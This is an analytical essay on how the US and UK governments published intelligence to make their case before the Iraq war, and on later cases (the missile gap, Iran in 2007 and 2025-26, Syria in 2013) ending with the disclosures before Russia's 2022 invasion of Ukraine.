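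The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, because of other purchases and the reassembly of nuclear staff. Only INR dissented on both the tubes and the programme. The tubes' tight specifications were also hard to explain. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets. It attributed much of this inconsistency to bureaucratic muddle and engineers' fear of their superiors, and found no evidence of a centrifuge project.

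Little of this argument reached the public at first. On 8 September 2002 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Iraq had tried to buy the tubes for centrifuges. That day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs". Dick Cheney, the vice-president, also linked them to a nuclear programme on NBC. Four days later Bush told the UN General Assembly that such tubes were "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon". The Times mentioned the dissent on 13 September but quoted an official who claimed that the best experts agreed with the CIA. Albright found government scientists nervous about discussing the case. One told him that officials could release whatever they liked but expected the scientists to stay silent.

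The CIA acknowledged in the white paper that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not tell readers that these included the government's own centrifuge experts. It attributed the opposing view to "most" specialists, but it was counting agencies, several of which had no particular knowledge of centrifuges.

### Drafting alongside London

British officials were writing their dossier while the Americans worked on the white paper. The two governments exchanged at least two drafts in 2002, and analysts discussed them by video link. On 9 September, Campbell told Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, that the dossier should be one that "complements rather than conflicts with" the American papers. Scarlett took his draft to Washington three days later.

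Pillar told the National Security Archive that such coordination was not unusual, though publication made everyone more careful. He said analysts wanted to avoid contradictions but did not expect the papers to match completely. If they still disagreed about a report, one government could print it and the other would say nothing about it. This spared both governments embarrassment, but it hid disagreements that would have helped readers judge the evidence.

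The clearest example is the estimate of how long Iraq would need to build a bomb if it obtained nuclear material abroad. The British draft of 10 September gave two years or more. On 12 September Bush told the United Nations that Iraq could do it within a year. British officials circulated his speech the next day to compare it with their draft, and Campbell then saw a version that gave one to two years. The CIA added "within a year" to its own paper. The Archive infers that the British shortened their estimate to fit the speech. The dates support this, but no document states the reason for the change.

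Tim Dowse, a Foreign Office official, told the Chilcot inquiry that his colleagues had at one point planned to leave out the tubes. After Cheney's television appearance, they felt that saying nothing about them would look odd, so they included the tubes with a warning that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

American pressure sometimes made British claims more cautious. The CIA's doubts about uranium from Africa helped persuade the British drafters to say that Iraq had "sought" it rather than "purchased" it. But in his January 2003 State of the Union address, Bush repeated the weaker claim and attributed it to the British government, although the CIA had declined to vouch for it. Listeners could easily have taken the British statement as independent confirmation.

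### Powell at the United Nations

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the administration's evidence to the UN Security Council. Many people trusted him more than they trusted his colleagues, and he had tried to remove doubtful material from the presentation, including the uranium claim. He told the council that he was giving it "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence".

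During the speech, Powell played recordings of Iraqi officers. In one, an officer dictated an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, which Powell presented as concealment. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, offered another explanation in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006). They argued that by late 2002 Saddam's government was trying to make sure it had nothing forbidden left for inspectors to find. Powell also made another conversation sound more incriminating when he read it aloud. In the State Department's own translation, an officer recalled an order to "inspect" scrap and abandoned areas, but Powell quoted it as an order to "clean out" those areas.

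Powell also showed satellite photographs of a munitions depot at Taji, north of Baghdad. He identified a truck beside a bunker as a decontamination vehicle, which he took as a sign of chemical weapons. INR's analysts had warned him that it might be a water truck, which crews also keep nearby when they move ordinary explosives. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the council nine days later that the movements in the pictures could just as easily have been routine.

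The most vivid part of the speech was about biological weapons factories on trucks, which Powell illustrated with drawings. He said the description came from an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one. The engineer was Curveball, a defector in Germany whose accounts reached the CIA through German intelligence and the DIA. The WMD Commission found that he had invented his story and had supplied virtually all of the American intelligence on the mobile factories. It blamed the DIA for not vetting him and CIA analysts for relying on him because he told them what they already believed. Powell also used information from another source whom the DIA had officially discredited almost a year earlier.

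Serious doubts about Curveball were circulating before the speech, but intelligence leaders did not pass them to Powell. According to the Senate committee's 2004 report, a Pentagon official who had met Curveball objected to using his claims the day before Powell spoke. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said.

Powell was warned more clearly about the tubes. On 31 January INR listed 38 claims that it considered weak or unsupported in a draft of the speech, and his team removed or changed 28. In a second memo, on 3 February, the bureau objected to the passage on the tubes because an American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and had similarly tight specifications. Powell still told the council that the tubes' precision "far exceeds US requirements for comparable rockets". Albright writes that comments from INR and the Energy Department were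 ignored, which is fair for this passage but not for the speech as a whole.

Powell did say that, while most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" disagreed. Houston Wood, a centrifuge specialist who had rejected the CIA's view in 2001, said Powell's account felt like "a slap in the face". The National Security Archive (2004) says the CIA misled Powell. That seems right about Curveball, but Powell's own analysts had told him what was wrong with the passage on the tubes.

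### Which statements did the intelligence support?

The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report dealt with the agencies' errors. The committee did not compare officials' public claims with the intelligence until 2008, in its *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*. It checked five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell, along with other statements, against hundreds of finished intelligence documents. It assessed whether the claims matched the intelligence of the time, even where that intelligence was wrong.

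The administration's statements that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons were largely consistent with what the intelligence agencies had told officials. So were its general claims about a nuclear programme, although a congressional official told the Los Angeles Times for *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* that they "didn't convey the disagreements". Crail adds in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that officials sometimes expressed more certainty than the agencies had, such as about weapons production and drones. The Senate committee's findings make it hard to argue that the administration simply invented the weapons.

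In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, Rockefeller (2008) told the Senate that the intelligence did not substantiate suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners or that Iraq had given the group weapons training. Nor did it confirm Cheney's claim that one of the September 11 hijackers had met an Iraqi agent in Prague. It also did not adequately support the claim by Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, that Iraq had buried weapons sites that air strikes could not destroy. Officials had also played down warnings about resistance and disorder after an invasion.

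The committee said outright that the intelligence contradicted one claim, that Saddam was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists for attacks on the United States. According to the NIE, he was avoiding such attacks for the time being but might resort to them if he thought an invasion was about to destroy him. This claim connected Iraq's supposed weapons most directly to American cities, and the intelligence suggested that an invasion would increase the danger of an attack.

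The committee approved the report by ten votes to five, with two Republicans in favour. Christopher Bond and three other Republicans wrote a minority view, complaining that the majority had excluded similar statements by Democrats and had not let the officials respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* quotes their complaint that the majority had "cherry-picked information".

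The complaint about the officials was reasonable, especially where a finding depended on what a speaker had meant to imply. The complaint about Democrats was weaker. Rockefeller answered that members of Congress did not see the president's daily intelligence briefings, and that the administration, not Congress, was pushing for invasion. Similar speeches by Democrats show that the beliefs were widespread, but do not make an unsupported claim accurate. Rockefeller went beyond the findings when he said the country had gone to war "under false pretenses", because by his own account the committee had not judged why officials said what they did.

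The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' weapons assessments. But its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding does not show whether the speeches represented that intelligence accurately.

### Why correction failed

Several of the doubts were public before the war. By mid-September 2002 newspapers had reported the dispute over the tubes. Democrats pressed the CIA to declassify more of the estimate, and in October, before Congress voted, Tenet released the judgement that Saddam was holding back from terrorist attacks.

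In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann tried to explain why these doubts had so little effect. He defined threat inflation partly as making claims about a danger that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. Scholars had often argued that open debate protects democracies from this, because the press, the opposition and independent experts expose bad arguments. Kaufmann thought this protection had failed over Iraq, partly because the White House controlled secret intelligence and could choose what to release. He also cited presidents' unusual authority on foreign policy and the shock of September 11, which had made people readier to accept the worst case.

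The tubes fit his argument well. Officials could describe secret evidence on television, while scientists who disagreed risked their careers or prosecution if they answered with classified details. But control of information can't explain why senators who could read the dissents did not use them. Other scholars focused on this silence in replies published in 2007. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argued that Bush's "war on terror" had become the accepted way of talking about security after September 11, leaving leading Democrats without a politically safe argument against the war. Jane Kellett Cramer blamed an older habit of treating support for military action as a test of patriotism. Both replies explain Congress's behaviour better than secrecy alone does, though fuller disclosure might still have made a difference.

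UN inspectors corrected the US case most directly. They returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had made more than 760 inspections by the end of February 2003. On 24 January the Washington Post (2003) reported that the inspectors were increasingly confident the tubes were not for enriching uranium. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. An international team of centrifuge specialists had also judged the tubes unlikely to be for centrifuges.

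Blix's reports on chemical and biological weapons were less conclusive. His inspectors had found no stockpiles, but Iraq had not accounted for materials it once held, and he told the council that it could not rule out that the materials still existed. American officials treated the missing records as evidence of hidden weapons, much as analysts had treated Iraq's explanation of the tubes as a cover story.

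Congress had voted in October, and by March American troops were in place around Iraq. The NIE relied entirely on information gathered before the inspectors returned, and Crail reports that neither the agencies nor the administration appears to have reassessed it before the invasion began on 20 March.

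## Has published intelligence ever held governments back from using force?

Governments usually publish intelligence to win support for action, as Britain and the United States did over Iraq, so there are few cases where publication kept a government from using force. The best candidate is an American estimate on Iran from December 2007, because President Bush later wrote that it had taken away his military option. British MPs refused to back military action against Syria in 2013, though the main claim in the published intelligence was well supported. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran, three months after its intelligence director had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In the oldest case, from 1961, publication probably calmed one side and frightened the other.

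### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. In his *Remarks* to the Senate in August 1958, John F. Kennedy warned that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964. The intelligence agencies disagreed on the numbers. In 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, Bird and Bird say there was little evidence for any of these figures and point out that the highest came from the service most likely to benefit from a large threat.

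President Eisenhower denied that there was a missile gap, but he could not explain why without revealing the U-2, the spy plane that was photographing Soviet territory. Meanwhile, Air Force officers leaked their own estimates to the press. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados said that when Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, refused to give senators the secret figures, Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12 instead. Dulles answered, and the New York Times reported that he had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

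Satellite photographs settled the question. The first successful satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers able to hit the United States, according to the State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50, but the real number was four.

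On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. Time magazine printed long extracts and reported that President Kennedy had approved the speech. Gilpatric gave figures for American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, but no count of Soviet missiles and no photographs, because the spy satellites were still secret. According to Real Time 1960s, a history site, he said only that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

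In a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric said the administration wanted the speech to convince Moscow that it was ready for any threat to Berlin, so he did not intend it as a plea for restraint. The administration also wanted NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces, and he found their defence ministers easier to deal with afterwards.

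The disclosure arguably calmed the American debate. Politicians could no longer easily claim that the country was defenceless, and Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with helping the government plan its weapons purchases better. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* adds that the myth had heightened tension and helped lead the United States to station missiles in Europe. But the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan told the library's audience that the White House had wanted 600 and the military chiefs 2,000, and that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called 1,000 the lowest number the chiefs would accept. The truth about Soviet strength may have helped McNamara refuse the rest, but the programme was still larger than the White House thought necessary.

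The argument that the speech alarmed Moscow comes mainly from Tim Naftali, another historian on the panel, who drew on Soviet leadership records. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew he was behind and had been bluffing, so his security policy depended on the Americans not finding out. When they announced that they knew, he told his colleagues that war was possible. He then put pressure on the United States around the world, which Naftali believes led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Kennedy brothers had a private channel to Khrushchev and could have told him without humiliating him, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested it. Naftali does not call the speech reckless, and he admits that nobody can know whether a private message would have worked better.

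Before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev had already announced a test of a 50-megaton bomb and dropped his year-end deadline for a settlement over Berlin, so the speech caused neither. Fred Kempe, in the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*, presents the speech as Kennedy's answer to the test announcement. Six days after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin checkpoint. Naftali's argument is more convincing about Cuba. The September estimate credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. Moving some of those missiles to Cuba was a quick way to make up for the shortage of long-range ones, though Khrushchev also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government.

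### Iran in 2007

On 3 December 2007 the American intelligence agencies released the main judgements of a new NIE on Iran. They stated with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". In 2005 they had judged, also with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Congress had asked for an unclassified summary, but Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, that he chose to release the finding himself because he thought it so surprising that it would leak anyway.

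The agencies had learned from Iraq how to present uncertainty. ODNI (2007) included a box explaining the difference between likelihood and confidence, and said it had tried to display disagreements prominently, but it did not publish the evidence. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, complained about the missing evidence and said the release had set back American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

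The complaint about definitions was more serious. A bomb requires both a working warhead design and highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In a footnote to their first sentence, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as warhead design and secret work on uranium. This left out the enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors and was continuing. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, objected that Iran had apparently stopped only the warhead engineering, while the more dangerous part, producing the bomb material, had sped up.

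The agencies gave the definition in a public footnote, but many readers would have taken "halted its nuclear weapons program" to mean that the danger had passed. In 2007 this misunderstanding made the threat seem smaller, the opposite of the effect that the vague word "weapons" had in the British dossier's 45-minute claim about Iraq. In the same opening sentence, which World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons* reproduces in full, the agencies also warned with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping the option of a bomb open. They thought Iran had stopped mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret nuclear work became known, which was a good argument for continuing the pressure.

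Bush wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. He also complained that other governments lost interest in new sanctions, although the UN Security Council adopted more in March 2008.

His account is the strongest evidence in the four cases that publication restrained a leader, but it does not prove that he would otherwise have attacked, because he also doubted that a strike would work and feared what it would do to Iraq. The estimate restrained him because he expected to have to justify a strike to people who had read it, not because it had persuaded him that Iran was harmless.

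### Syria in 2013

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying a nerve agent killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted to join American strikes in response and recalled Parliament for 29 August. That day the government published a letter from Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, who wrote that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to be responsible. The committee had met twice to discuss the evidence, and its *Syria* (2013) records that all its members agreed.

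Publishing the committee's own letter avoided some of the faults of the Iraq dossier. The government set out its legal case separately, and Day acknowledged what the committee did not know. BBC News' *Syria conflict* quotes his main caveat, that the committee had high confidence in everything except the regime's motive for such a large attack at that time. Day also described the intelligence as "limited but growing".

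He published little of it. His case relied heavily on earlier attacks and on the committee's view that the rebels could not have carried out this one. The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* criticised the lack of scientific evidence and the failure to explain the motive. British government scientists found traces of the nerve agent sarin in samples from the area, but they finished their tests too late for the debate, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons.

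The US government published its own, more detailed assessment the next day, including satellite detections of rocket launches and an intercepted conversation involving a Syrian official. It estimated that 1,429 people had died, including at least 426 children, while the JIC had reported at least 350 deaths in total. The two figures did not strictly conflict, since the British one was a minimum, but neither government gave the public enough information to tell which was closer to the true number.

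By then the Commons had rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272. Cameron had promised a second vote before any British strike, so the motion would not have authorised an attack, but he accepted the result as final. Two days after the vote, President Obama said he would ask Congress for approval. A Senate committee voted in favour, but neither the full Senate nor the House voted on using force, because in September Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a plan Russia had proposed.

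Iraq clearly affected the British debate. Cameron told MPs that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and conceded that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible. The Labour opposition wanted "compelling evidence" before any action. But MPs also worried about whether strikes would be legal, what they would achieve and whether Britain would be drawn into a civil war. Thirty Conservatives and nine Liberal Democrats voted against their own government. The margin was 13 votes, so distrust left over from Iraq could easily have decided the result, but so could any of the other objections. The vote count doesn't show how many MPs doubted the intelligence and how many believed it but still opposed bombing.

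The main claim was well supported. UN inspectors confirmed in September 2013 that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin, though their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets. In February 2014, a UN human rights commission found that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. The Syrian government denied responsibility.

### Iran in 2025

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025) reported that she also said people within the regime were discussing nuclear weapons more openly. She told the committee that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was its largest ever and unprecedented for a country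 without nuclear weapons. The headline of Gandhi's *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest* included both the finding on weapons and the size of the stockpile.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. When reporters reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he first said he did not care what she had said, then said she was wrong. Gabbard said the media had taken her words out of context. She wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to. This was compatible with her testimony, but it shifted the emphasis from what Iran had chosen to do to what it could do. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites.

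Iran Times (2025) pointed out that American intelligence agencies had been making the same judgement as Gabbard since 2007. Bush thought he could not attack in spite of that judgement, while Trump rejected it. Their attitudes to the agencies explain part of the difference. Trump also did not ask Congress to approve the strikes, so doubtful members could not vote them down, whereas British MPs had been able to vote down military action in 2013. And Israel had already started the war, on the basis of its own intelligence.

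The facts in Iran had changed as well. In 2007 Iran had no uranium enriched close to weapons grade. In May 2025 international inspectors reported that it had about 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Enriching uranium to that level is most of the work of reaching the 90 per cent used in weapons. Someone could accept all of Gabbard's testimony and still argue for preventive force, which is used to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Kissinger had made much the same point in 2007. A published judgement that a rival has not decided to build a weapon is therefore good evidence against a leader's claim that it has, but weak evidence against a claim that it soon could. Trump mostly made the first kind of claim, saying that Iran was very close to having a weapon, so the public had good reason to ask him for evidence.

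### The claims of 2026

The same dispute arose again when the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that "if we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon". Two weeks later, in a written statement for the Senate Intelligence Committee, Gabbard said the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild it. Time (2026) reported that her statement appeared to contradict one of Trump's main reasons for the war.

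It is hard to see how both statements could be true. International inspectors had been unable to verify what happened to Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes, so there were still grounds for concern. But Iran would have needed to recover that uranium, probably enrich it further and build a warhead within two weeks. Trump offered no public evidence that it was about to do so.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies had judged Iran to be an imminent nuclear threat. According to ABC News (2026), she replied that only the president could determine what was imminent, and Ossoff answered that this was precisely her job. A president must decide whether a danger justifies war, but analysts can estimate how soon a country could have a bomb and how likely it is to build one, as they had done in public since 2007. When a congressman asked Gabbard in the House whether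 she stood by her 2025 testimony, she said that "context matters" and that she stood by the agencies' assessment, ABC News reported.

Her statement on enrichment might have made the war harder to justify if she had published it in February. By the Senate hearing on 18 March, the United States had been fighting for more than two weeks.

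## How did Washington and London decide what to reveal before Russia invaded Ukraine?

In mid-October 2021 President Biden's advisers told him that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine that winter. The American and British governments first passed the warning privately to Kyiv, Moscow and their own allies, but many of the allies did not believe it. From December the two governments also published a series of short claims about what Russia was about to do, without revealing their sources. In Washington, officials from several departments proposed the claims, and the intelligence agencies decided which ones they could release.

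### The picture in October 2021

Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine that April, but tension seemed to ease after Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva in June. In July, Putin published an essay claiming that Ukrainians belonged to a single Russian nation. In September, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts noticed that Russia's Zapad exercise was larger than the previous year's and used a different mix of forces.

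For the October briefing, Jones writes, the agencies combined intercepted communications, reports from human sources and satellite images. Russia was stockpiling munitions and food where its troops had gathered. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Biden to expect simultaneous attacks on several fronts once the ground had frozen hard enough for tanks. The advisers thought that two forces would come from the north and seize Kyiv within days, and that Russian military intelligence would eliminate Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, and install a government friendly to Moscow. Some of Biden's officials thought Putin was only trying to intimidate Ukraine, but British intelligence agreed with the American assessment.

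Commercial satellites could photograph Russia's troops. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, points out that outsiders had plenty of evidence of Russia's capabilities but little of its intentions. The secret intelligence mattered mainly because it covered what Russia planned to do with the troops.

Biden's three priorities were to help Ukraine defend itself, keep NATO united and avoid a war between the United States and Russia. He also hoped to deter Putin, but a warning could help with these priorities even if Russia invaded anyway. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, set up a "tiger team" from several agencies to plan for everything from a Russian show of force to the occupation of most of Ukraine.

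### Private warnings came first

At the G20 summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October, Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, found an invasion plausible.

A few days later Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow. In *Spycraft and Statecraft*, Burns says Biden sent him to warn of the consequences of "the attack we knew they were planning". Putin was isolating in Sochi because of the pandemic, so Burns spoke to him by phone from the Kremlin. He described the American concerns and how an invasion would harm Russia. According to Jones, Burns came home believing that Putin had already decided to attack. Dylan and Maguire note that an earlier CIA deputy director, John McLaughlin, had sometimes made similar trips to Moscow to let the Russians know what Washington knew without exposing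 how it knew.

In mid-November Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members in Brussels. Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had in place. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff, or feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Haines also met the alliance's intelligence chiefs, some of whom "dismissed the idea of an invasion out of hand", according to *A War Foretold*, a February 2026 reconstruction by Shaun Walker of the Guardian.

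The Ukrainian government was divided over the American warnings. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, warned Zelensky at the Glasgow climate conference on 2 November. Zelensky thought the information was too vague and feared that repeating it would cause an economic panic. He also wondered why the United States had sent mainly defensive weapons if the danger was so urgent. His foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, later asked American officials for details and got none. But Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said publicly on 20 November that he expected an attack in January or February and that his assessment was "almost the same" as the Americans'.

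The private warnings became more specific over time. On 12 January Burns told Zelensky that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, north-west of Kyiv, and use it to fly in troops. The main public releases contained no such operational detail.

### Why the allies doubted

The memory of Iraq contributed to doubts about the warnings. Dylan and Maguire think many people assumed that politicians were again exaggerating ambiguous intelligence, and Jones says the Iraq failure had weakened American credibility. The agencies made these doubts harder to overcome by withholding most of their raw intelligence for fear of leaks. The allies asked for more proof and received some, but Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced.

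But Iraq does not explain all of the doubt. The French and German objections that Jones reports were about the Russian army rather than the American record. The French and Germans were right that the force was too small to take Kyiv, but wrong to assume that Putin would see this and hold back. That November, a European diplomat quoted by Harrington said, "We don't see that there is intention on Putin's part so far." He had seen the evidence of a build-up but drew a different conclusion about its purpose.

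After about a month of briefings and telephone calls, the allies still had not accepted the American forecast, but the two sides agreed to start planning in case it was right. This was enough for the allies to begin discussing sanctions and military aid.

### The case for publication

Allied scepticism was reportedly one reason the administration moved towards publication, especially after Burns returned from Moscow without any concession. It cannot be the only reason, because the public releases contained less evidence than Haines had presented in private, and so were unlikely to persuade an analyst in Paris who had rejected the classified version.

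Publication could also reach people whom private briefings could not. In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia had taken over Crimea while Moscow denied they were Russian. Several of Biden's officials had worked for President Obama at the time, and they expected Russia to invent another excuse, so they planned a "prebuttal", which would rebut the excuse before Russia used it. An official told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that sharing intelligence gave allies a common understanding of Russia's plans and helped to "frustrate Russia's ability to create false pretenses".

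Officials also had better ways to support their claims than their predecessors had in 2002. Private companies sold detailed satellite images, and people near the border posted videos of military convoys. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and his colleagues expected this material to support at least part of what they said.

Publication risked more than exposing sources. A New York Times report carried by The Japan Times in February 2022 raised the possibility that the releases might be provoking Putin when American intelligence officials believed he had not made up his mind. Putin said that week that Washington was trying to draw him into a conflict so that it could impose sanctions. Zelensky's advisers worried that the predictions might help start a war.

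### How an item got cleared

Sullivan discussed with the intelligence chiefs how they could release some of the material, and Biden then ordered them to begin. Jones describes the procedure as simple:

1. The interagency team picked classified information that it wanted to share with other governments or the public, usually because it might spoil a Russian military plan or propaganda story.
2. The team submitted this information to the intelligence agencies.
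3. The agencies' experts decided what they could share with allies, what they could make public and what had to stay secret. They would not reveal the sources or methods behind any of it.
4. Officials announced the approved version at a press briefing, gave it to a reporter or passed it to another government.

The intelligence agencies were reluctant to publish some of their most sensitive information. The White House understood their reluctance but argued that publishing it early might deny Putin an excuse to invade.

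Time described how the NSC handled a similar release in 2023, when American officials feared that Serbia might invade Kosovo. Sullivan approved his Europe team's request to publish some of the agencies' intelligence on a Serbian military build-up. The NSC's own intelligence staff rewrote the details to hide their origin and then sent the request for clearance.

The agencies could share intelligence quickly when they had to. On the evening of 22 February 2022, Blinken and other senior officials heard that Russia was about to launch its full invasion. Brett Holmgren, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, attended the briefing and recalls it in Nepal Page's copy of *The Age of Intelligence Diplomacy*. Kuleba was still in the building, so Holmgren and one of Haines's deputies left the meeting to draft a version he could see. Within 15 minutes, Holmgren had clearance to show it to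 him. Kuleba then told Zelensky to prepare the country for war.

The State Department calls this use of secret information "intelligence diplomacy", a term that covers private briefings as well as public releases. AFCEA reports that officials set up "guardrails" for deciding whether and when to lower the classification of intelligence so that more people could see it, including rules to protect sources and methods. Under *ICD 405*, a directive for the American agencies, a senior intelligence official is to find out policymakers' priorities through the NSC and the State Department and keep an annual list of the main ones. The directive lists shaping the views of foreign leaders among the purposes of intelligence diplomacy.

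Jones describes the vetting as a way to protect sources. An agency could therefore clear a sentence as safe to publish without agreeing that the claim was as certain as it sounded. Sounding too certain had been the main fault in the Iraq documents. Dylan and Maguire distinguish between sharing intelligence written mainly for governments and using intelligence that officials have collected or spun to influence outsiders. They believe London and Washington did both.

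Harrington worried that if policymakers kept asking for material to publish, analysts might unconsciously start looking for intelligence that supported the policy. He also worried that if policymakers published without consulting the agencies, the agencies might restrict who could see sensitive reports, leaving the mid-level officials who do most policy work less well informed. He wanted intelligence officers involved in disclosure decisions so that they could explain the risks, with elected leaders still responsible for the policy.

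### The main releases

The two governments published most intensively between mid-January and mid-February 2022.

| Date | Who released it | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | White House, through the Washington Post | Russia was planning an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops |
| 14 January 2022 | Pentagon | Russia had sent operatives to stage a false-flag attack in eastern Ukraine |
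| 20 January | US government | Russian intelligence was recruiting Ukrainian officials for a puppet government |
| 22 January | British Foreign Office | Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev as Ukraine's leader |
| 28 January | US officials, through Reuters | Russia was moving blood supplies close to Ukraine |
| 3 February | State Department | Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian atrocity |
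| 11 February | White House | The invasion could begin "any day now" |
| 17 February | Blinken, at the United Nations | Russia would invent a pretext and then attack |

Jones calls the December release a trial run. Officials spoke anonymously but gave the newspaper an unclassified document and a map with satellite photographs. They said Russia might use 100 battalion tactical groups, its main combat units, and that 50 were already in place. Readers could compare the photographs with commercial ones. But the figure of 175,000 was a forecast of the force Russia would assemble, and as The Japan Times pointed out, nobody could get it from a satellite image.

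The January claims about covert operations were harder to test. John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, said Russia had already positioned a group to stage an attack that would look like Ukrainian violence against Russians or Russian speakers. Six days later the US government named four people it said were helping Russian intelligence, including two sitting members of Ukraine's parliament. Naming them made the accusation more specific, but the public still had no way to judge whether it was true.

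The report about blood supplies was more useful as evidence of Russia's intentions. Armies move tanks and artillery for exercises or to frighten their neighbours, but stored blood spoils within weeks and frightens no one, so moving it suggests that commanders expect casualties. Dylan and Maguire make a similar argument about field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition, asking why Russia would gather so much of this for a bluff.

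### Britain's part

Britain's assessment matched that of the United States partly because the two countries had been collecting and analysing intelligence on Russia together since mid-2021. This joint work gave the British government good reason to be confident, but it also made their agreement weaker confirmation than it looked, since the two may have relied on some of the same sources.

On 22 January the Foreign Office said it had information that Russia was looking to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and named Murayev, a former member of Ukraine's parliament, as a possible candidate. It published no evidence, and Murayev denied the claim, saying that Russia had banned him from entering Russia. The Japan Times reported that the Pentagon had encouraged Britain to make the plan public. The release therefore served American policy too, though newspaper readers would probably have taken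 it as a separate British warning.

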